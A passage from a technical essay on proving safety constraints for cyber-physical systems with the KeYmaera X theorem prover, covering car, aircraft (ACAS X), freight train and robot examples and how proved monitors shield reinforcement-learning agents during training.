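This is false. When x = 0, v = 20 and e = 45, the first inequality holds, since 40 ≤ 45, but the second fails at t = 0.5, since 54.35 > 45. The guard adds nothing because it repeats what the invariant already guarantees.

A failed proof attempt doesn't by itself show that a constraint is insufficient, since a different invariant might have worked. But the counterexample here corresponds to a run that the controller permits and that ends in a collision, so no invariant could have made the proof succeed.

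The step that fails also reveals what is missing. Fulton and colleagues' tutorial builds the whole design this way, starting from the naive invariant x ≤ m for a car that must stop at m. For the braking case, the prover has to show that x + vt − bt²/2 ≤ m for all t ≥ 0, where b is the braking rate. That doesn't follow from x ≤ m, but eliminating t leaves the condition that would make it true:

> v² ≤ 2b(m − x)

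The designer adopts this as the new invariant. It is the braking-distance condition in another form. Next comes acceleration, with the guard left blank. The proof gets stuck again, and the leftover condition, rearranged, is

> 2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(AT² + 2vT)

This is the look-ahead constraint. For the car in the example it reads 10 × gap ≥ 543.5, which gives 54.35 metres again.

Quesel and colleagues try something similar with a stop sign and no restriction on acceleration. Their prover, KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, leaves a condition that amounts to the braking-distance formula. It also generates a counterexample in which the car starts 23 metres before the sign at a speed of 986, almost three times the speed of sound if the unit is metres per second, and is 75.79 metres past the sign a tenth of a second later. No car drives that fast, but the designer's assumptions did not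 exclude it, and the same flaw exists at ordinary speeds.

In the tutorial slides *KeYmaera X*, Fulton (2017) reports that most early proof attempts fail because the designer left out an obvious assumption. For example, if the designer forgets t ≤ T, the car may drive on indefinitely without another decision. Forgetting t′ = 1 has the same effect, because the clock never advances.

In one of Fulton's examples, an aircraft must circle below a boundary at height h. The controller picks a circle with radius r ≤ h around the origin, and the aircraft follows x′ = y, y′ = −x, which keeps x² + y² equal to r². The proof that the aircraft stays at or below h fails at its last step, even though the constraint r ≤ h seems clearly sufficient. The counterexample is r = −2, h = −2, x² = 3 and y = −1. These values satisfy x² + y² = r² and r ≤ h, but y is above h. They are allowed because the designer never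 stated that a radius can't be negative.

### A natural extension that fails near a standstill

For a car with only two actions, an engineer could fairly argue that a theorem prover is unnecessary. The look-ahead constraint requires only school physics, and Quesel and colleagues derive it by hand, with two integrals, before they prove anything. But even small extensions can introduce mistakes that are hard to see.

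Suppose the agent may choose any acceleration a between −B and A. It seems natural to put a in place of A:

> gap ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/2B

Hunt and colleagues use a guard of this form in an introductory example that contains misprints. At 20 m/s, the guard gives sensible results. The car needs a gap of 50 metres to hold its speed, and with a gap of 45 metres it has to brake at at least about 2.4 m/s².

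Now take a car moving at 1 m/s, 0.11 metres from the obstacle, with B = 5 and T = 0.5 as before. The agent chooses to brake at 4 m/s². The right side of the guard is 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.1 metres, so the guard permits the action. But at that braking rate the car needs 0.125 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle.

The guard fails because it evaluates the equations at t = 0.5, a quarter of a second after the car stops. By then, according to the equations, the car would have reversed to where it started. The proof's acceleration case relied on the speed v + At never being negative, so that the left side was largest at the end of the cycle. With a = −4, an attempted proof fails at that step because the speed in the formula goes below zero and the left side peaks when the car stops, halfway through the cycle.

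Designers can repair this in at least two ways. They can add a separate case for actions that would stop the car within the cycle, with v²/2|a| as the required gap. Or, like Quesel and colleagues, they can keep A in the guard for every acceleration the agent might choose and always allow full braking. The second repair is sufficient because no permitted acceleration takes the car further than A would, but it is stricter than necessary. With a gap of 52 metres at 20 m/s, it would forbid the car to hold its speed even though 50 metres is enough.

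A bump at walking pace is harmless for a car. But the faulty guard differs from a correct one only in a case that an engineer checking the formula at motorway speeds would miss, even though this is about the simplest control problem there is. IBM's claim that safety constraints are hard to get right therefore seems well founded.

### What KeYmaera X checks

To prove the train formula in KeYmaera X, an engineer enters the formula and usually the invariant. The prover then breaks the claim into smaller ones by applying axioms. Each axiom says how to replace a claim about a program with simpler claims about its parts. For example:

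> [α ; β]P ↔ [α][β]P
>
> [α ∪ β]P ↔ [α]P ∧ [β]P
>
> [?Q]P ↔ (Q → P)

The second of these is the reason the proof had one case for braking and one for accelerating. If P has to be true after either program, it has to be true after each. For a differential equation with a known solution, another axiom replaces the motion with the solution at every time t. Write G for the look-ahead constraint. Leaving out the condition v ≥ 0, the case for acceleration then unfolds like this:

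```
Inv → [?G ; a := A ; Plant] Inv
Inv → (G → [a := A][Plant] Inv)
Inv → (G → ∀t (0 ≤ t ≤ T → x + vt + At²/2 + (v + At)²/2B ≤ e))
```

The last line contains no programs and no motion, only arithmetic.

Many differential equations have no polynomial solution. For those, the prover can use differential invariants, which establish a property from its rate of change without solving the equation. The braking case above worked this way, using only the fact that x + v²/2B has a rate of change of zero. For the circling aircraft, the rate of change of x² + y² is 2xy − 2xy = 0, which proves that the aircraft stays on its circle without using sines or cosines.

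Fulton, Mitsch and colleagues describe in *KeYmaera X* how the program keeps invalid steps out. Its small core creates proof certificates, each a data object recording that a conclusion follows from certain premises. Only the core can create certificates, and only by applying its rules and axioms (49 axioms in the 2015 version). The rest of the program, including the search procedures and the user interface, can read certificates but can't change them, so bugs there can't lead to a false proof.

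Quesel and colleagues note that fully automating proofs is provably impossible for hybrid systems in general, so the engineer may have to supply the invariant. KeYmaera X does search for invariants, and the developers' page at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *KeYmaera X Theorem Prover for Hybrid Systems*, lists a dedicated tool for generating them. The invariant can come from any source, because a bad guess makes the proof attempt fail, as x ≤ m did, but can't make a false formula provable.

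A different kind of program handles the arithmetic at the end of each branch. Statements built from real numbers, addition, multiplication, comparisons and "for all" or "there exists" are decidable, meaning that a computer can always determine whether they are true. The method, quantifier elimination, replaces a statement about all t with an equivalent one that doesn't mention t. For a car moving forwards, it turns "x + vt − Bt²/2 ≤ e for all t ≥ 0" into "v² ≤ 2B(e − x)". Quantifier elimination also produced the missing constraints from the failed attempts above.

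KeYmaera X sends these questions to outside software such as Mathematica, which is therefore part of the trusted base. The prover stores each arithmetic fact separately, so an engineer can recheck it with a different program.

Although the problem is decidable, the worst-case time for quantifier elimination grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables, so each additional variable can square it. Quesel and colleagues mention a realistic model of braking that includes the car's mass, brake torque, friction and air resistance and would add five variables. They therefore replace it with a single new variable, the braking rate, which can take any value between b and B. The look-ahead constraint then has to use b, the weakest braking that engineers can guarantee. If b is 4 m/s² in the example, the car needs 65.4 metres of room to accelerate instead of 54.35, but the proof covers every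 braking rate in the range, even one that varies from moment to moment.

### Infinitely many states and unlimited time

The letters in the formula stand for any real numbers that satisfy the stated conditions, so when KeYmaera X proves the case for acceleration, the proof covers every position, speed and moment within the cycle, and every combination of A, B and T. Induction then extends the result from a single cycle to a drive of any length.

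Testing covers far less than a proof. If engineers tried every speed from 0 to 40 m/s and every gap from 0 to 200 metres, both in steps of 0.1, they would test about 800,000 starting states and miss the infinitely many in between. A one-minute drive from any of these states includes 120 decisions, and with two choices each time, there are about 10³⁶ possible sequences. Fulton and colleagues ask how many test cases would be enough. No finite number can establish a claim about all of these drives unless there is also an argument, such as an invariant, that the untested cases behave like the tested ones.

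Statistics can support the weaker claim that failures are rare. But Hunt and colleagues consider collecting enough data to show this unrealistic for a learned policy, and Fulton and Platzer call testing alone intractable for systems such as self-driving cars.

Testing can still be the quickest way to reject a bad constraint. A single simulated drive, with an agent that accelerates whenever the constraint allows it, would show that the braking-distance constraint fails. The faulty guard for gentle braking is much harder to catch. At 1 m/s, with the agent braking at 4 m/s², the car hits the obstacle only if it starts between 10 and 12.5 centimetres away. A tester would have to know to check that range, whereas the proof attempt stops at the faulty step even if no one suspected it.

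## Constraints in aircraft, trains and robots that proof attempts tested

The faulty constraints in the previous section were small examples, mostly built for teaching. Researchers have also attempted proofs about systems that engineers designed for real use, including an aircraft collision avoidance system, the brakes of freight trains and a navigation method for robots. In each case, experts already had a way of choosing safe actions before researchers tried to prove which constraint was sufficient.

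### Advice to pilots from an optimised table

The US Federal Aviation Administration has been developing ACAS X, a system to prevent mid-air collisions. When another aircraft, the intruder, comes too close, ACAS X gives the pilot one of 16 advisories, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". The advisories are meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

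ACAS X's advisories come from a table that its designers computed by solving a Markov decision process. A near collision has a large negative value. Each advisory has a small negative value, because pilots won't accept a system that interrupts them too often. ACAS X picks the action with the highest expected value. Like a penalty in an agent's reward, this method balances safety against other goals and doesn't guarantee that any particular advisory is safe.

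Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, set out to determine when the advice is safe. The table defines more than 29 million regions, too many for a direct proof. They therefore first proved, without using the table, in which situations each kind of advisory prevents a near collision, and then compared the results with the table.

Take an advisory to climb at a rate of u or more. The pilot has to accelerate upwards at a rate of at least a, usually a quarter of gravity, until the aircraft reaches u. If the aircraft now climbs at v, with all vertical speeds measured relative to the intruder, the lowest it can be after t seconds is

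> y(t) = vt + at²/2 until it reaches u, and y(t) = ut − (u − v)²/2a from then on

The pilot may climb faster than this, so only an intruder that stays below the aircraft or off to the side is certain to be safe. For an intruder at horizontal distance r, closing at speed s, and at relative height h, the condition is

> at every t ≥ 0: |r − st| > 500 or h < y(t) − 100

KeYmaera X checked the proof that no near collision occurs if every advisory meets this condition. An aircraft's computer can't quickly test whether a condition holds at every t, so Jeannin and colleagues also worked out an explicit formula and proved it equivalent. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) reports shortening the step that transfers the safety proof to the explicit formula from over 200 proof commands to 16.

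The table stores values for 648 billion combinations of positions, speeds and previous advisories. Jeannin and colleagues took about eight days to check them on a cluster with 480 processor cores. They counted a state as a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the proved condition and some other advisory would have met it. For the condition above, they checked about 196 billion states in which ACAS X had not yet issued an advisory, and found about 15 billion counterexamples, or nearly 8%.

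In one of them, two aircraft are 4,000 feet apart and approaching head-on at 200 feet per second, so they meet in 20 seconds. The intruder is 600 feet higher and descending at 25 feet per second, while the pilot's own aircraft is climbing at 33. If both carry on, their relative height changes by 58 × 20 = 1,160 feet, and the pilot passes 560 feet above the intruder. But the table's advisory is "do not climb". A pilot who levels off at a quarter of gravity rises only another 68 feet while the intruder descends 500, which leaves

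> 600 − 500 − 68 = 32 feet

between them. The advisory turns a safe encounter into a near collision, unless ACAS X corrects it in time.

When the researchers ran many of the counterexamples through the full ACAS X system, it resolved many of them by issuing later advisories that corrected the earlier ones. The designers had intended this, since a mild advisory that ACAS X can strengthen later disturbs the pilot less. The proved condition was stricter than the design required, because each advisory had to be safe even if the pilot followed it forever.

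Jeannin and colleagues therefore proved a second condition, which an advisory meets if a later one can still prevent the near collision. The number of counterexamples fell to between 32 million and 899 million, at most 0.14% of the 648 billion states, depending on how quickly they assumed pilots would react and how sharply they would manoeuvre.

The remaining cases are more worrying. In one, the pilot's aircraft is descending at 2,000 feet per minute, and an intruder 300 feet above it is descending at 3,000. The table's advisory is to maintain the descent. The strongest descent advisory is for only 2,500 feet per minute, so the intruder would still catch up. If ACAS X then switches to a climb advisory, it takes effect seven seconds after the first advisory, which is too late. An initial advisory to climb would have kept the aircraft apart.

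Not every counterexample is dangerous, because the proved conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, the second condition fixes the later advisory in advance, whereas ACAS X chooses it based on how the encounter develops. The comparison could also have missed dangerous advice, because it assumed that both aircraft's positions were known exactly and covered only the states stored in the table, although ACAS X interpolates between them. Jeannin and colleagues therefore call it a thorough test of the table rather than a verification.

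Their proofs also assume that the intruder flies straight. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) drops this assumption and treats the encounter as a game between the pilot and the intruder. It proves that, under certain conditions, the pilot always has a manoeuvre that avoids the intruder, whatever the intruder does within stated limits. The limits are necessary because no strategy can guarantee escape from an intruder that is strictly more manoeuvrable.

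The "do not climb" flaw was in the actual table of a development version of ACAS X, not just in the proof's model. The developers had already found it independently in simulation and were fixing it.

### Freight trains on slopes

A freight train must not pass the point where its movement authority ends. The train model in the previous section treats braking as constant and the track as level. In *Verified Train Controllers for the Federal Railroad Administration Train Kinematics Model*, Kabra, Mitsch and Platzer (2022) use a more realistic model from the US railway regulator, which includes slopes, curves, air and rolling resistance, and air brakes whose force builds up gradually as the pressure change travels along the train. According to Kabra and colleagues, every earlier proof about train motion left out at least two of these effects.

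A stopping-distance formula can safely ignore curves and resistance, because they slow the train and leaving them out overestimates the distance. But ignoring a downhill slope or the delay in the brakes can make an otherwise proved controller unsafe. For example, a train that brakes at 0.3 m/s² on level track needs 667 metres to stop from 20 m/s. On a 1% downhill slope, gravity reduces that braking by about 0.1 m/s², and the train needs about 990 metres.

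Kabra and colleagues' simplest proved constraint allows for the steepest slope on the railway, which adds an acceleration of m:

> gap > vT + (A + m)T²/2 + (v + (A + m)T)²/(2(B − m))

This is the look-ahead constraint with A + m in place of A and B − m in place of B. Here B counts only the braking available immediately, without the air brakes. The proof requires B to be greater than m, which rules out trains whose locomotives can't hold them on the steepest slope. Kabra and colleagues note that existing braking algorithms make the same assumption. In one of their simulations, an underpowered train that violates this requirement starts from rest on a 3% downhill slope and rolls past its stopping point before the air brakes have built up enough force.

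The simple constraint is sufficient but makes trains brake earlier than they need to. The researchers refined it to account for the actual slope, the time the air brakes take to build up, and resistance, and each refinement needed a new argument. The slope a train will meet in the next few seconds depends on its speed, which also depends on the slope. To resolve this circularity, they first assumed the steepest slope throughout, which gives a crude upper limit on speed. They used this limit to bound how much the slope can change, which gives a better limit on speed.

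Because resistance grows with speed, the exact equation for the train's speed involves tangents, and a computer can't always decide arithmetic that includes them. The researchers used a polynomial approximation instead and had to prove that it never underestimates the stopping distance. Their proof compares the real train with an imaginary "ghost" train that always accelerates as much as the estimated worst slope and curve allow, and shows that the ghost train is never slower than the real one.

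The existing algorithm they compared against doesn't use a proved formula. It predicts the stopping distance by simulating the train's motion in small time steps, then adds a safety offset. Kabra and colleagues simulated a loaded freight train travelling at 60 miles per hour through a dip in the track and tried 400 end points for its movement authority. The existing algorithm's prediction was too short for 19 of them. For one of the 19, they compared where the train would stop:

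| Controller | Where the train stops |
|---|---|
| Existing algorithm with its safety offset | 2,021 feet short |
| Existing algorithm without the offset | overshoots by 9 feet |
| Proved controller | 332 feet short |

With its offset, the existing algorithm was safe here but missed its performance target of stopping no more than 1,000 feet short. The generous margin hid a real flaw in the prediction. Kabra and colleagues say that for any time step, they can construct a case in which the prediction is too short, but the overshoots they show all come from the version without the offset. In this comparison, the benefit of the proof was letting trains safely stop much closer to the limit, not preventing a collision.

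The researchers did all of this in their own simulation, with their own implementation of both controllers. *Designing a Verified Train Protection System* (2023), a summary of the project, reports no overshoot in any scenario they checked, but acknowledges a gap between the research and what the industry would find useful. Existing assurance relies on tests and simulation. In guidance to railway inspectors, Lauby (2020) allows companies to replace field tests of braking with laboratory models, provided they have validated the models to the regulator's satisfaction.

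### Robots among people and furniture

A wheeled robot can avoid obstacles with the dynamic window algorithm, a well-known method from 1997. The robot considers only speeds and curves that let it stop before the nearest obstacle, and picks whichever brings it closest to its goal. The algorithm assumes that the robot can change speed instantly and that obstacles don't move.

*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) cites an earlier project that used a theorem prover to show that a C program implements this algorithm correctly. The project had only a pen-and-paper argument that following the algorithm keeps a moving robot safe, so it did not formally verify that the constraint in the code was sufficient.

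Mitsch and colleagues gave the robot limited acceleration and proved a constraint for each of several meanings of "safe". Static safety means never hitting a stationary obstacle, and the distance it requires is the same as in the look-ahead constraint. If obstacles can move at up to V, the robot also needs room for an obstacle to approach while it stops, which adds

> V(T + (v + AT)/B)

This gives passive safety, meaning the robot never collides while moving. Someone may still walk into it once it has stopped, which no robot can prevent. Passive friendly safety also requires the robot to stop where an approaching obstacle has enough room to brake.

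The following distances are calculated from their formulas for a robot that moves at 1 m/s, accelerates and brakes at 1 m/s², and decides every 0.05 seconds. Obstacles move at up to 1 m/s in every row but the first.

| Guarantee | Further assumption | Gap needed to accelerate |
|---|---|---|
| Static | obstacles never move | 0.60 m |
| Passive | exact measurements and full braking | 1.70 m |
| Passive | position may be wrong by 0.1 m | 1.80 m |
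| Passive | speed may be wrong by 0.1 m/s | 1.92 m |
| Passive | brakes may deliver only 80% of their force | 2.10 m |
| Passive friendly | obstacles react within 0.5 s and brake at 1 m/s² or more | 2.70 m |

For this robot, a constraint that is sufficient among furniture gives barely a third of the distance needed among people. Mitsch and colleagues also calculate that with the nearest obstacle 1.25 metres away, as in a corridor, the robot's top speed is 1.48 m/s if obstacles stand still and 0.77 m/s if they can move. In a doorway with 0.25 metres of clearance, the corresponding speeds are 0.61 and 0.12 m/s.

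They report no flaw in the dynamic window algorithm itself. Their proofs confirm that its approach is safe for stationary obstacles and show what has to change when obstacles move. A robot that used the stationary version in a busy corridor could hit somebody, but the fault would be in using a version that assumes obstacles don't move.

Mitsch and colleagues identify an easy mistake in extending their own constraint. If the robot may choose any acceleration, replacing the maximum with the chosen value gives an unsafe distance whenever the robot would stop before its next decision. The guard in the previous section failed near a standstill for the same reason. Mitsch and colleagues handle that case with a separate formula, and the proof then succeeds.

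Other revisions made the constraint less strict. The first version assumes that the robot might travel the full length of its path towards an obstacle. A robot driving at 4 m/s around a circle 0.64 metres across would therefore need more than 4 metres of clearance if it made decisions once a second, although it never gets further than 0.64 metres from where it started. Mitsch and colleagues added an alternative test based on the obstacle's distance from the robot's curved path.

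### How often expert constraints prove wrong

Nobody has a reliable estimate, and these three cases can't provide one. Researchers choose systems where they expect a proof to be useful, and a paper that reports errors is easier to publish than one that reports none. Companies also keep much of their work private. *Verifying the Safety of a Flight-Critical System* (2015) notes that realistic studies that aren't proprietary are hard to find.

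A sceptic could also argue that better testing would have been enough. Simulation had already exposed the "do not climb" flaw in ACAS X. The train algorithm's errors appeared when Kabra and colleagues tried 400 stopping points in a simulator, and railway engineers could have run that test without a proof.

None of the three papers documents a flaw that extensive testing had missed and a proof attempt then found, which would be the best reply. The closest candidates are the other ACAS X counterexamples. Jeannin and colleagues turned some of them into test encounters for the developers, but don't say whether earlier simulations had already exposed the same problems. The proved conditions clearly helped the researchers decide where to look, because they let them check hundreds of billions of states without simulating each encounter.

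Two of the three cases therefore support the claim that experts' methods can fail in situations their designers meant to cover, but they don't show how often such a failure would get past good testing and cause an accident. To measure that, researchers would have to choose a sample of constraints before knowing whether they were sufficient, try to prove each one sufficient, and publish every result, including those that found no problem.

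## How the proof is carried over to a learning agent

The proofs so far cover every choice that `ctrl` permits. A learning agent chooses which action to take, perhaps with a neural network that nobody has verified. The proofs apply to the agent only if `ctrl` permits each action it takes in the state where it takes it. Engineers therefore need a test of this condition that a computer can run at every step, and an argument that passing the test is enough for the proofs to apply.

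### Turning the proved controller into a test

Testing the safety property gives no warning of a crash, and testing the loop invariant also detects the danger too late. The car from earlier, at 20 m/s and 45 metres from the obstacle, satisfies the invariant. If the agent then accelerates for half a second, the invariant is false at the next test, but by then the car can no longer stop before the obstacle. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) makes the same point about a water tank that must not overflow. The tank's invariant, that the level lies between empty and full, still holds when the tank is full and the controller is opening the inlet.

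The test has to examine the decision as well as the state. Mitsch and Platzer derive such a test from the proved model with a method they call ModelPlex. The result is a controller monitor, a formula that compares the values before the controller acts with the values afterwards. It is true only if some run of `ctrl` leads from one to the other. Write a⁺ for the acceleration that the agent has chosen. The condition is then

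> ⟨ctrl⟩ (a = a⁺)

which means that at least one run of `ctrl` sets the acceleration to a⁺. Evaluating this directly in a moving car would be slow, because the formula still contains a program with choices in it. KeYmaera X therefore takes it apart with axioms, much as it does in a safety proof. With G for the look-ahead constraint, the train's controller gives

```
⟨(a := −B) ∪ (?G ; a := A)⟩ (a = a⁺)
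⟨a := −B⟩ (a = a⁺)  ∨  ⟨?G ; a := A⟩ (a = a⁺)
(a⁺ = −B)  ∨  (G ∧ a⁺ = A)
```

This derivation has an "or" where the safety proof had an "and", because safety requires every available choice to be good, while the monitor needs only one choice that matches what the agent did. Evaluating the last line takes only arithmetic. At 20 m/s and 45 metres, G is false because it requires 54.35 metres, so the monitor accepts only braking. At the same speed and 60 metres, it accepts both actions.

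A full monitor also checks that the controller has changed nothing it shouldn't. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) has a small example, a car whose controller sets the velocity directly and whose position p must stay above zero. Its monitor is

> p⁺ = p ∧ p + Tv⁺ > 0 ∧ t⁺ = 0

If the car is at 10 metres and decides every half second, a velocity of −18 m/s passes because the car will still be at 1 metre when the next decision is due, but −22 m/s fails. The condition p⁺ = p rules out software that overwrites the variable for the car's position, and t⁺ = 0 restarts the clock. The formula doesn't depend on how the controller reached its decision, so engineers can apply it to a black-box controller.

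Each step of the derivation replaces a formula with an equivalent or stronger one, and KeYmaera X checks the step. The monitor therefore comes with a machine-checked proof that `ctrl` allows every action the monitor accepts. Because some steps may strengthen the formula, the monitor may also reject some actions that `ctrl` allows.

The time-consuming work is done before the car moves. Evaluating the finished formula for particular numbers takes time proportional to its length, which Mitsch and Platzer measured by counting arithmetic, comparison and logical operators. Their controller monitors had 12 operators for the water tank, 78 for a cruise control and 163 for a system that adapts a car's speed to the speed limit. Rounding errors could make a false comparison appear true, so Mitsch and Platzer compute with intervals that are certain to contain the exact values, and accept a decision only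 if the comparison holds across the whole interval.

Someone still has to turn the formula into code. For the experiments in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer translated the monitors into Python by hand, so the safety guarantee also depends on that unverified translation being correct. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) instead used verified compilation to turn the proved model into an executable controller, which they tested on ordinary robot hardware.

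### Justified speculative control

Fulton and Platzer put the monitor inside a standard reinforcement learning loop and call the result justified speculative control. Write CM(s, a) for the controller monitor. The loop also uses a model monitor, MM, which tests whether the last observed change of state fits the environment model. Slightly simplified, the algorithm is:

```
 1  s ← an initial state
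 2  while the episode is not over:
 3      if MM accepts the last change of state:
 4          allowed ← every action a for which CM(s, a) is true
 5      else:
 6          allowed ← every action
 7      a ← choose(allowed)
 8      s′ ← the state that follows when the agent takes action a
 9      update(s, a, s′)
10      s ← s′
```

Line 1 puts the agent in a state that satisfies `init`. On the first pass through line 3, the system has not moved yet, which MM accepts, so the agent goes on to line 4. There the controller monitor removes every action that `ctrl` does not allow. At 20 m/s and 45 metres, this leaves only braking.

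Lines 5 and 6, the speculative part, let the agent try any action once the world has stopped behaving as modelled. They should never run as long as the model fits.

In line 7 the learning algorithm explores in its usual way, but only among the allowed actions. For example, it might pick the allowed action with the highest estimated reward most of the time and a random allowed one otherwise. The world responds in line 8, and the agent learns from the result in line 9. `choose` and `update` are placeholders for whatever algorithm the designer prefers. Fulton and Platzer used Q-learning, which keeps a table estimating the long-run reward of each action in each state, but a neural network would also work.

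The published listing contains a mistake that affects implementation. On every pass, it gives MM the initial do-nothing action instead of the latest action. The formal definition that follows the listing uses the latest action.

### Why any learning algorithm is safe behind the monitor

Fulton and Platzer's safety theorem has three main assumptions. The formula `init → [{ctrl; plant}*] safe` must be valid, and both monitors must come from it. Learning must start in a state that satisfies `init`. And the environment must be accurately modelled. If a(s) is the state just after the decision and E(s, a) is the state that the agent really reaches next, this last assumption is

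> for every state s and action a: if `ctrl` can go from s to a(s), then `plant` can go from a(s) to E(s, a)

For the car, the brakes must deliver the deceleration in the model, and the next decision must never come later than T. Fulton and Platzer also assume that the agent observes the whole state directly, so the position and speed it acts on are the true ones. Under these assumptions, every state the agent visits while learning is safe.

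Fulton and Platzer leave the details to a technical report, but Hunt and colleagues write out the proof for a closely related algorithm. It is an induction that uses the loop invariant Inv from the safety proof:

1. The first state satisfies `init`, and `init` implies Inv, so Inv holds at the start.
2. Suppose Inv holds in state s. The agent takes an action that the controller monitor accepted, so the decision is a step of `ctrl`. Because the model is accurate, the motion that follows is a step of `plant`.
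3. KeYmaera X has proved Inv → [ctrl; plant] Inv, so Inv also holds in the next state.
4. Inv therefore holds in every state the agent visits, and Inv implies `safe`.

This argument does not depend on the reward, `choose` or `update`. So it holds at the start of training, when the agent's choices are close to random, and it would hold even if the designer had mistakenly rewarded collisions.

Step 2 also requires MM to accept every change of state that fits the model, because it assumes that the agent was on line 4 and not on line 6. But Fulton and Platzer note that ModelPlex monitors can raise false alarms if the derivation used stronger formulas. A false alarm from the controller monitor only stops the agent from taking a useful action, but one from the model monitor would let the agent take any action, even though the model was right. Hunt and colleagues' algorithm doesn't have this problem,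 because it leaves out the model monitor and always enforces the controller monitor.

### Some safe action must always exist

Line 4 could produce an empty set, but the algorithm as listed assumes it never does. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer call this assumption "action availability" and make it part of the definition of a learning process.

A rule that covers only the next step easily breaks this assumption. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, point out that a state can be safe and still have no action that keeps the system safe, as when a car is going too fast to stop before an obstacle. The car is in such a state after its mistaken acceleration, when it is moving at 21 m/s with 34.75 metres left. Suppose a rule forbids only actions that lead to a collision within the next half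 second. The car can brake at full strength for two seconds without breaking the rule. It then has 2.75 metres left and is still moving at 11 m/s, so every action breaks the rule.

To repair such a rule, designers would need to know all the states from which a disaster is unavoidable, which Kresse and colleagues call the losing set. Computing this set exactly is undecidable for sufficiently general hybrid systems. With a loop invariant, designers don't need the exact losing set, because the invariant only has to describe some set of safe states that the controller never leaves. It may exclude other states from which the car could have stopped.

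The safety formula doesn't cover the availability of actions, so engineers have to prove it separately. They can state the requirement as

> Inv → ⟨ctrl⟩ true

which means that `ctrl` has at least one complete run from every state in the invariant. For the train this is obvious, because braking has no guard. If every action has a guard, it takes a calculation. Suppose the agent may choose any acceleration a between −B and A under the guard

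> gap ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/2B

This is the guard that failed for gentle braking near a standstill. For full braking, a = −B, its right side becomes

> vT − BT²/2 + (v − BT)²/2B = v²/2B

which is the ordinary braking distance. The guard therefore permits full braking in exactly those states where the invariant holds. Its fault lies in permitting too much, and an agent within the invariant always has an action.

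The computer also has to find a permitted action in time. In their test problems, Hunt and colleagues describe the permitted set explicitly and draw from it at random, which is possible because the constraints are simple. They warn that drawing efficiently from a set with a more complicated shape can be hard, even when checking a single action is quick.

### Moving the monitor into the environment

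In Hunt and colleagues' version, the monitor is in a wrapper around the environment, not in the learning algorithm. The agent may choose any action. If the monitor rejects it, the wrapper substitutes a permitted action, drawn uniformly at random, and the agent receives the resulting state and reward. The safety proof is the same induction, except that the environment can be random, so the model must include every next state that has a non-zero probability. It may also include next states that never occur.

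The wrapper turns the original environment E into a new one, E′. Let T(s, a, s′) be the probability that action a in state s leads to s′. The new probabilities are

> T′(s, a, s′) = T(s, a, s′) if the monitor permits a in s
>
> T′(s, a, s′) = the average of T(s, b, s′) over all permitted actions b, otherwise

and the rewards change in the same way. This is the random replacement described earlier, expressed as a change to the environment.

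E′ is an ordinary Markov decision process with no constraint attached. If somebody has proved that a learning algorithm converges to the best policy, the result still applies, unless it relied on a special property of E. What the designer wants, however, is a good policy for the original task. Hunt and colleagues prove that the two problems have matching solutions. They call a policy safe if it only ever picks actions that the monitor permits, and they show two things:

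- A safe policy earns the same expected reward in E and E′, because the wrapper never intervenes.
- Every policy in E′ has a counterpart in E that is safe and earns the same. To construct it, take the probability that the policy gives to forbidden actions and spread it evenly over the permitted ones.

Let V be the highest expected reward that any safe policy earns in E. A safe policy that earns V in E also earns V in E′. No policy can earn more in E′, because its counterpart would then be a safe policy in E that earned more than V. An optimal policy in E′ therefore earns V, and its counterpart is optimal among the safe policies in E. If learning improves a policy in E′ without making it optimal, its counterpart's expected reward in E still rises by the same amount.

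The guarantee applies to the counterpart, which may differ from the policy the agent learned. In a state where the monitor permits only braking, every action in E′ makes the car brake. The agent has no reason to learn to brake there, and its policy may well be to accelerate. If it is, and somebody removes the wrapper after training, the car will accelerate. The monitor therefore has to stay on when the agent is in use.

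### An overcautious monitor lowers the optimum

Since "safe" in this theorem means "permitted by the monitor", the best policy the agent can find depends on how cautious the monitor is. Suppose monitor φ₁ permits only some of the actions that monitor φ₂ permits. Every policy that is safe under φ₁ is then also safe under φ₂, so the best achievable rewards satisfy

> V(φ₁) ≤ V(φ₂)

The theorem puts no limit on the difference. The train's monitor, for example, recognises only full braking and full acceleration. When applied to the car at 20 m/s with 45 metres left, it rejects braking at 3 m/s², although the look-ahead calculation requires only 43.85 metres and the car would stop in time. The agent has to brake as hard as it can, and training cannot teach it to stop more gently. Feng and colleagues note that when engineers have only a conservative model, the resulting shield may force overly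 cautious behaviour. Mitsch likewise notes in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* that shielding confines optimisation to options that somebody has engineered and verified.

Engineers can widen the permitted set, but they have to prove that the wider constraint is sufficient, as Kabra and colleagues did each time they refined their train controller.

### What the agent learned about following a car

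Fulton and Platzer tested their algorithm on a simulated cruise control. The follower can brake relative to the leader, speed up relative to it or, once their speeds match, hold that speed. The proved model always permits braking and puts a look-ahead constraint on speeding up. They trained one Q-learning agent with the monitors and another without, then ran each learned policy from 12,848 starting states from which full braking would avoid a crash.

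A run could end with the follower crashing, falling so far behind that it lost track of the leader, or holding a steady distance.

| Training steps | Monitors | Crashed | Fell behind | Held steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | on | 0 | 12,559 | 289 |
| 1,000 | off | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
| 10,000 | on | 0 | 12,538 | 310 |
| 10,000 | off | 10,462 | 2,291 | 95 |
| 100,000 | on | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
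| 100,000 | off | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The monitored agent never crashed, while the unmonitored one still crashed from about four in five starting states after 100,000 steps. The theorem predicts no crashes when the model is accurate, so the monitored agent's result mainly confirms that the implementation works.

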